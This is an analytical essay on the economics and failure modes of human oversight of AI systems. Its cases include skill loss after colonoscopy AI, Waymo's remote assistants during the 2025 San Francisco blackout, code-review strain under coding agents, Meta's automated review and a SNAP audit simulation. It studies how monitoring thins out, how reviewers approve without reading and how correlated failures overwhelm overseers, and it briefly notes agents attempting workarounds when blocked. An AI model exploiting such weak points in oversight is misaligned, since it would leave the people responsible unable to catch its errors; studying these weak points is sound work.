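Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it has had one direct test in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 procedures, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

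The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors to the two periods, so differences between the patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, and that the number of procedures nearly doubled during the study. Budzyń and colleagues have published a correction that restores a missing variable, the reason for each colonoscopy. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully rather than lost any ability, and they might quickly become careful again once they knew they were working without it.

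Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. The result therefore still appears unreplicated.

In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. If the six-point fall is real and AI brings only the smaller of these gains, doctors would still find adenomas in more patients overall if they used AI in more than about 40% of procedures. This estimate is rough because the patients differed between studies and the loss could grow after three months. Most of the extra adenomas were small, at least in the trial with the larger gain, and neither trial measured how many cancers the AI prevented.

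Programmers may lose skill in a similar way. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers relied on AI to learn a new software library. The programmers gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code without help. This shows that they learned less, not that they forgot what they knew, but either way a team needs people who can read and debug code.

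### How much practice keeps a skill

Singh and colleagues also offer a model of how much work people have to do to stay capable of taking over. Let h be the share of the work that goes through a person and π the probability that the AI fails. On the work left to the AI, the person loses skill at a rate γ. On the work they take part in, they gain skill at a rate φ multiplied by π, because the model assumes that they learn from having to manage when the AI fails. Their skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss:

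φ·π·h = γ·(1 − h)

Solving for h gives the share of work that keeps their skill constant:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If, for example, φ = 1 and γ = 0.1, people have to handle 50% of the work themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. A better AI gives people fewer failures to learn from, so they need to do a larger share of the work to get the same practice. Handling 91% of the work would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

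A firm, however, can have an incentive to let its workers' skills decline. In the model, if workers can't move to another employer, a firm with a more reliable AI involves them less because it will rarely need them to take over. This can be sensible, since a rarely needed skill is worth less. But the firm in the model loses only the revenue from a failed task. If a failure also harms customers or bystanders, the firm will maintain less skill than is best overall. Singh and colleagues find that competition for workers can increase a firm's investment in skill, though the firm may then invest in its most skilled workers instead of its least skilled.

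Nobody has measured γ or φ for people who supervise AI. Bauer puts the required share at 92% for radiology and 75% for software development, but says the values behind these figures are rough placements, not estimates. The rate of skill loss for radiology rests partly on the disputed colonoscopy study. The 30% failure rate for software comes from studies of security flaws in code from earlier AI tools.

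The assumption that people learn only when the AI fails matters even more. Bauer also considers the possibility that checking a correct result teaches something. With the same φ and γ as before, the required share becomes:

| AI's failure rate | Only failures teach | Correct results teach a tenth as much | Correct results teach half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% |
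| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves, but it hardly changes in the last column. Bauer thinks people learn very little from checking correct results, and cites the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But that experiment measured how people judged a case with the AI's suggestion in front of them, not what they learned from it. How much people learn probably depends on how they check. A developer who clicks "yes" on a prompt gets almost no practice, while a radiologist in MASAI who read the image before switching on the marks was practising the skill whether or not the software was right. Most of those radiologists had been reading more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and 44% fewer would still leave at least 2,800.

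Planted test cases could help here too. If an AI fails 1% of the time and planted failures bring the total failure rate to 10%, the formula's requirement falls from 91% to 50%, provided people learn as much from planted failures as from real ones.

The formula also applies to each person's own work, so a firm doesn't have to keep everyone in practice. Suppose a company with 100 developers wants five who can take over from its agents. If those five do 91% of their work by hand, the company gives up the agents' help on less than 5% of its work. That loss is manageable, but only five people would be able to respond if many agents failed at the same time.

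## Do the remaining failures arrive together? Evidence from robotaxis

Whether five people are enough depends on how often agents fail or ask for help at the same time. Robotaxis are a good test case because thousands of cars run much the same software, rely on a small team of people for help with uncertain situations, and stop in public view. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

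### How a car asks for help

When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a human remote assistant. Software chooses an available assistant who is certified for that kind of request. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's driving system uses or rejects the advice. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, this usually takes seconds, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

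Assistants don't watch the cars between requests, whereas the safety operator in the Uber crash was supposed to watch the road throughout. Assistants also don't steer or brake. Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and as of February the company had used it only in training. Having assistants respond only to requests spares people hours of watching, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help.

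Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 cars. These figures date from 17 February. The ratio may have changed since, because Waymo was deploying cars to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

In February the fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an assistant's paid time, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph, which is only a guess, a safety operator in every car would have worked about 267,000 hours a week, or 23 times as many as the assistants. On an ordinary day, cars that request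 help when uncertain are much cheaper to supervise than cars that each need a safety operator.

### An invented queue

Waymo keeps its request rates secret, so the rates in this example are made up. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 vehicles. If each car asks once every two hours, the fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour, enough to keep 12 or 13 assistants busy. Judging by that average alone, the company might seem to employ far too many assistants.

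If all 3,000 cars requested help at the same moment, the last one would wait about 21 minutes. A local emergency affects fewer cars, but they may request help repeatedly. Suppose a power cut leaves 600 cars needing help at a dark traffic light after every two minutes of driving. The rest of the fleet still needs 20 answers a minute, which leaves 120 a minute for these 600 cars. Each car therefore gets an answer only once every five minutes and spends three of those minutes standing still.

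If the power cut affected 300 cars, there would be almost no queue, and each stop would last about half a minute. Doubling that to 600 cars would make each stop more than five times as long. To bring stops back down to half a minute, the company would need about 130 assistants on duty, ten times as many as are busy under the ordinary workload.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the reply. Two filings with California's utilities regulator, one from Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), give the sequence:

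| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights go dark. Waymo reports no notable trouble at them for the first few hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and cars wait longer for answers. |
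| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | A fire crew sets out for a burning building. A Waymo car blocks another crew on its way there. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day. |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, emphasised that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo later told the regulator that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops. Waymo had 829 cars in the area during those hours, so each stopped about twice on average.

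More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases where someone had to retrieve a car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's own count of 62 retrievals by its crews or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

The cars did fairly well if each crossing is judged separately. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings, and Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. The harm came from so many stops happening within the same few hours on the same few streets. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car might not have been able to move even after receiving a prompt answer.

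Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. But by Waymo's own account, the software was part of the cause. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size. Asking before crossing is sensible for a single car but became dangerous when hundreds of cars did it at once.

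### What the blackout cost the city

Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than usual that day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven recorded incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city considers these counts too low because its staff put running services ahead of writing reports.

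The two and a half hours of dispatcher time cost the city perhaps a few hundred dollars. But the dispatcher lost those hours during an emergency, when a delayed ambulance can lead to a death. A comparison of assistants with safety operators leaves out both the lost time and the danger. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco are in effect subsidising robotaxis.

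Waymo also had an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars the information they would otherwise request. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives told the city's supervisors that they had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people they had added.

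Marking an area is probably much cheaper than keeping enough people on standby. The company in the invented example needed 60 more assistants. Keeping them on duty around the clock at $25 an hour, also an invented figure, would cost $36,000 a day, or about 63 cents per ride at Waymo's February volume. A software update that makes most of the requests unnecessary costs far less, but it helps only in the kind of emergency the company designed it for.

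Later blockages had different causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). They were stuck in the crowds leaving a fireworks display (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). On 18 November, several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

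Waymo had already reduced its fleet before the November storm (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, whatever the cause, but costs the company fares. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will offer fewer cars or call in more staff if necessary. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*), but a car in the middle of a city intersection has fewer safe places to go.

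California has moved some of the cost back to the companies. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. A company can meet that limit during a disaster only if it also keeps staff waiting on ordinary days. The rules also give companies two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that officials have closed, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Texas is introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders there, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports.

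Companies in California must now also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) shows the rule covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. At most about 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have to be reported. The utilities regulator collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports and released the blackout figure voluntarily.

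### The right question and the wrong answer

Having enough assistants solves the problem only if they answer correctly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

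This account comes from the preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars a month earlier, after similar incidents. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

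The escalation worked. The car detected its uncertainty, stopped, and sent the assistant a question about the one fact that mattered. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car followed the answer even though it can reject bad advice. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, which may have made the bus look inactive.

Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or two, but if an assistant wrongly answers "No", the car could pass the bus and kill a child. A car that is unsure could therefore wait until the bus leaves, without asking anyone. Alternatively, Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes. That would catch more mistakes, but each of these questions would need two answers, so a queue would form sooner in an emergency.

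Long queues may also make individual answers worse. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and speed, and the two goals conflict most when hundreds of cars are waiting. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes this effect in its cost model, but the published figures on the blackout cover only delays, not wrong answers.

### What Markey asked and what Waymo answered

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote assistants and published the results in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants help. Only Waymo had assistants abroad, with about half working in the Philippines and holding local driving licences instead of American ones. Average signal delays between car and assistant ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.

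Markey also doubts the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, citing the Austin case. He suggests in his report that a missing US licence or a slow connection might have contributed, but neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the question is about a stationary bus. The case is good evidence that a car may follow bad advice, but it provides little evidence about overseas staff.

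In a letter to Markey before the report, Waymo said that request rates are trade secrets and a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of their requests themselves. It prefers to cite its safety record. Waymo calculates that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By August, it was claiming 16 times fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) also finds the record improving, with caveats.

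A reduction of that size could easily outweigh the harm from a few bad evenings. But crash statistics leave out the main harm from the blackout, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance hasn't crashed. The average request rate that Markey asked for would leave it out too, since cars that request help once every two hours on average might never cause a queue, or might cause a terrible one twice a year. Regulators would learn much more from the number of requests per assistant in the busiest hour and the longest waits.

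### Standby and the size of the fleet

Standby was one of the costs in the ledger at the start, and its size depends on how far requests coincide. Suppose N agents each have a probability p of asking for help in a given minute. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' requests, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two always ask together. The average number of requests per minute is N·p, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is

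√( N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ] )

If p is 1%, a firm that wants capacity for the average plus three standard deviations has to be able to answer this many requests per minute:

| Correlation between agents | 1,000 agents (average 10) | 10,000 agents (average 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 1,044 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice in a comparison of two agents, but it doubles the capacity that 1,000 agents need and triples what 10,000 need. It also removes most of the advantage of a large fleet. If requests are unrelated, a fleet ten times as large needs only about seven times the capacity, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out. With a correlation of 0.01, it needs nearly ten times the capacity. Real emergencies are rarer and more extreme than this formula implies, so a margin of three standard deviations may not be enough.

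Waymo expects its cars to need help less often per mile as they improve, and plans to adjust staffing accordingly. But fewer requests on ordinary days would justify fewer assistants only if peak demand also fell. San Francisco wants emergency planning requirements to grow with the size of a company's fleet, which makes more sense if many cars can need help at once.

### Software agents that share a model

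The case for expecting the same from software agents is based on reasoning rather than on an incident like the blackout. Thousands of coding agents run on the same model and pass their actions to the same automatic reviewer, so a faulty update to either could change all of them overnight. A shared service can also fail, as the traffic lights did. If a popular code host went down, agents everywhere would meet the same obstacle, try similar workarounds and run into the same blocks. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, so many users could start receiving prompts within the same few minutes.

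But those prompts would go to each agent's own user, so a surge would interrupt many people once without creating a queue. The robotaxi comparison fits better where a few people oversee many agents, such as a company's security team or the five developers whose skills it has kept up. A stopped coding agent is also less disruptive than a stopped car, unless it stopped partway through changing a live database. Agents that share a model still work on different tasks at different times, so their requests should be less alike than those of cars in the same blackout.

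Missed failures that arrive together are a greater worry, because nobody receives a request that would alert them. The hypothetical company with 10,000 actions a day misses about 1.1 harmful ones. Suppose its engineers can repair four a day. If the misses are unrelated, there will be only about two days a year with more than four. If the same yearly number arrives in batches of 50, because one misunderstanding affects every agent at once, a batch will arrive roughly every six weeks and take more than 12 days to repair. The average, and any saving calculated from it, is the same in both cases.

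When requests share a cause, though, a person may be able to answer them all at once. Waymo's blackout marker works this way, and a firm could similarly tell all its agents to wait until the code host is back. This can replace most of the standby staff, provided the software can identify the requests as the same. But a mistake like the one in Austin would then apply to every agent that had asked. An answer that settles a thousand requests deserves far more care than an ordinary approval, and having a second person check it would cost very little.

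## What organisations spend on overseeing agents

Whether a firm pays for a second reviewer depends on how it uses the time its self-checks save. It can have people read the important cases more closely, cut review hours, or produce more work. If it produces more, reviewers stay as busy as before but give each piece of work less attention.

### How supervision changes with experience

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Auto mode didn't exist yet, so its classifier wasn't checking the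 actions these users approved automatically.

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. The figures fit that, but they would also fit if experienced users were overseeing less. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. The rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users would be interrupting slightly less often per action.

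Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users leave more than 90% of turns alone, which is acceptable if nothing was wrong with those turns.

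The curve may also reflect differences between light and heavy users. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval before acting in 11%. These questions could replace some human monitoring, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

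The best evidence that overseeing agents can take less effort comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, they went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A Claude model judged which tasks succeeded, but the two trends together suggest that staff intervened less because they had less need to.

Data from Anthropic's other customers suggests otherwise. People were involved in some form in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If people were saving their attention for difficult work, one would expect them to be more involved in complex tasks, although complexity isn't the same as risk and approving every step of a long task is impractical. To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to measure what share of Claude's mistakes users catch at each level of experience.

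### Short runs and expert checks

Many firms limit how many steps an agent can take without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, in fields from banking to healthcare. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% relied on people to check its output and 52% used a model as a judge, often alongside people.

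A step limit is a poor measure of spending on oversight. An agent that pauses every ten steps for a ten-second approval takes one second of a person's time per step. An agent that runs for 100 steps and then needs an hour of expert checking looks far more independent, but it takes 36 seconds per step.

Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, whose answers give a better idea of what organisations spend money on. Teams described the cost of running even the most expensive models as negligible next to the cost of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. In at least two teams, including one that helps clinicians get insurance approvals, a model scores its confidence in each answer and experts review the doubtful ones. These teams also pay experts to check a random sample of the confident answers, even though nothing has flagged them.

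Among respondents with a deployed agent, 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks and 12% wanted to reduce risk. The researchers collected the answers in 2025, largely through their own networks and events, so the results can't show how common these practices are now.

### Where reviewers' time went

Software companies have better records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

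The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Automatic reviewers covered about 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% after it. Applying the published shares of human review to the growth in volume gives this rough picture:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
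| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The share of the company's pull requests that drew written human comments fell from 39% to 21% because the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. The number of reviews with written comments rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. About 88% of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or received no human review.

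This would be a real saving if the code stayed as good. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and any decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the number of comments understates how much they read.

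Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. Among merged pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because fewer changes received written human comments.

The result is consistent with the economists' prediction that firms will spend too little on attention, but doesn't prove it, because a company that correctly judged most of the additional changes to be harmless would have done much the same.

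### Tired reviewers

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Of those asked to compare review with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it more draining and 24% disagreed. In addition, 47% said they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often.

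Of the respondents who used AI to review code, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it improved the speed. Yet they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than non-users did, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suspect that people with heavy loads are more likely to turn to AI, so the tool may not be the cause. Faster reviews also bring little relief if more pull requests arrive to fill the time.

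The survey contains some evidence that reviewers' attention is moving to more important matters, as 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. However, code authors used to do part of this work. Some interviewees had to reconstruct what a change was for because its author had not read the code closely enough to explain it. And 62% said that reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, a loss that might not show up in a company's accounts for years.

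About 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) covers a different group, 239 reviewers who ranked eight activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Writing feedback had an average rank of 6.06 for agent-written changes and 5.25 for human-written ones. Reviewers seem to spend a larger share of their time judging whether they can trust agent-written code, although a ranking can't show whether total review time has increased.

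Many firms also have agents review their own work. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote, and 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automatic code review and benefits if people think review is a bottleneck. In public projects that use agents, people and tools still review agents' changes less often than human ones, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that the gap is narrowing.

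### The price of an automatic review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average cost of a thorough automatic review at $15 to $25 per pull request. A team of agents spends about 20 minutes on each review, but a person still has to decide whether to approve the pull request.

At an assumed $100 an hour for a developer, $20 buys 12 minutes of human time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of active work to guide an average change from review to acceptance. On those numbers, a $20 automatic review pays for itself if it shortens the human work by a fifth or prevents an average of $20 in later losses. Cheaper tools exist, and Anthropic describes its own as the expensive option.

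Review becomes expensive when agents produce a lot of code. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged 43 pull requests each in April 2026. Reviewing all of them at Anthropic's prices would cost about $650 to $1,090 per developer per month. The company was then spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, up from $42 in July 2025.

Human review probably still costs much more than the software. The median in Newman and colleagues' survey was six to ten hours of review a week, which costs $2,600 to $4,300 a month at $100 an hour. That is three to five times the Claude Code bill, though the two figures come from different companies. A manager who sees an invoice for the software but not for review time could easily try to save money on the smaller expense.

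Anthropic's engineers got more feedback for the money, with the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rising from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this doesn't establish that the reviews justified their cost, because a correct finding may still not be worth anyone's time.

### Reviewing only the exceptions

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has gone further and lets some changes skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR. An AI-written change normally has to pass three tests:

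1. It comes from an approved source and doesn't touch restricted code.
2. A risk model places it among the safest changes, usually the safest half for sources with a good record and the safest fifth for others.
3. A language model reads the change and finds no sign of danger.

A change that fails any test goes to a person. One that passes them all takes effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, including some written by people, and put 331,720 into effect. The changes it reviewed caused incidents in live services at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and Meta's engineers reversed them one-third as often.

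Those comparisons are less impressive than they look because RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should do well whoever reviews them. In one example of the risk model's performance, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, making a flagged change about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. More relevant evidence comes from experts who examined the incidents that RADAR's changes did cause and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

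Adams and colleagues want to free people to review riskier changes, but they measured speed, volume and safety, not how long people then spent on the risky ones. Meta also had little spare review time to redirect, because developers were producing 51% more changes each than a year earlier and the average human-submitted change contained about twice as much code.

Organisations can also decide where to spend a limited review budget by sorting changes by the effort they are expected to take. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and the size of the change to predict which of 33,707 agent-written pull requests would take the most work. Reviewing the top 20% would cover 69% of the high-effort ones. But a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous. Anthropic's automatic reviewer flagged a one-line change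 that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and a rule based on size would have let that change through without review.

### Flagged cases and ordinary review in food aid

American food aid is a clearer comparison because the government already measures the errors. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. Every month, state auditors closely re-examine a random sample of cases to check whether each household received the right amount. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which can come to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

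In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, an AI system flags specific discrepancies and people check only those. In the second, a statistical model ranks whole cases by risk, and people search the riskiest for errors without flags to guide them. The third combines the two, with people checking the flags first and then searching the unflagged cases.

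The simulation covers the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) whose error rates start at 6% or more. The last column varies which kinds of error the AI can detect:

| Method | Brought below 6% | If the AI detects fewer or more kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 | 14 to 27 |
| Risk ranking and ordinary review | 25 | 25 |
| Flags first, then ordinary review | 26 | 25 to 27 |

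In the median jurisdiction where both worked, ordinary review with risk ranking cost about seven times as much as the mix. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, and the state's share of the labour cost is $2.50. Since 80% of flags are real and reviewers fix 80% of the real ones, each correction costs about $4. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes, or $5, and fixes any errors there half the time. If one part in ten contained an error, each correction would cost about $100.

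Flags can't catch errors that leave no trace in the file. An AI can compare a payslip with the income a caseworker entered, but it can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. Under the main assumptions, flag checks remove at most 64% of the errors the AI could detect. A state with a 10% error rate has to remove 40% of its errors to reach the threshold, so flags alone are enough only if the AI could detect at least roughly 63% of those errors. In Massachusetts, the flags ran out before the state reached the threshold. In California, flags were enough to reach it, with about a tenth of the staff time that ordinary review needed.

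Ordinary review therefore protects against uncertainty about what the AI can detect. In the pessimistic case, the flags-only approach loses five of its 19 jurisdictions, while the mix loses one of its 26. Software teams are similarly unsure what their automatic reviewers can detect, but few could work out how much ordinary review they need, because they have no equivalent of the monthly audits.

The simulation did not use a real AI tool, and its costs cover only reviewers' labour. The ten-minute assumption also seems to favour the AI. In one state, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, whereas the simulation allows 20. If ordinary checks were that fast, the sevenfold gap could shrink to less than twofold. Chohlas-Wood tried shorter and longer checks and many other changes, and the mix stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions every time. He did not model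 reviewers becoming less careful as real errors get rarer, which would matter most when they search unflagged cases.

### Legal minimums

The SNAP penalty charges states for errors, which gives them a reason to pay for review. The European Union's AI Act requires oversight directly. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

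The two-person rule sets a clear minimum on spending. The general duty is much less definite, because it doesn't specify a number of hours or a catch rate, though it does rule out assigning oversight to an untrained employee with no power to stop the system. The Act originally applied most of these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category.

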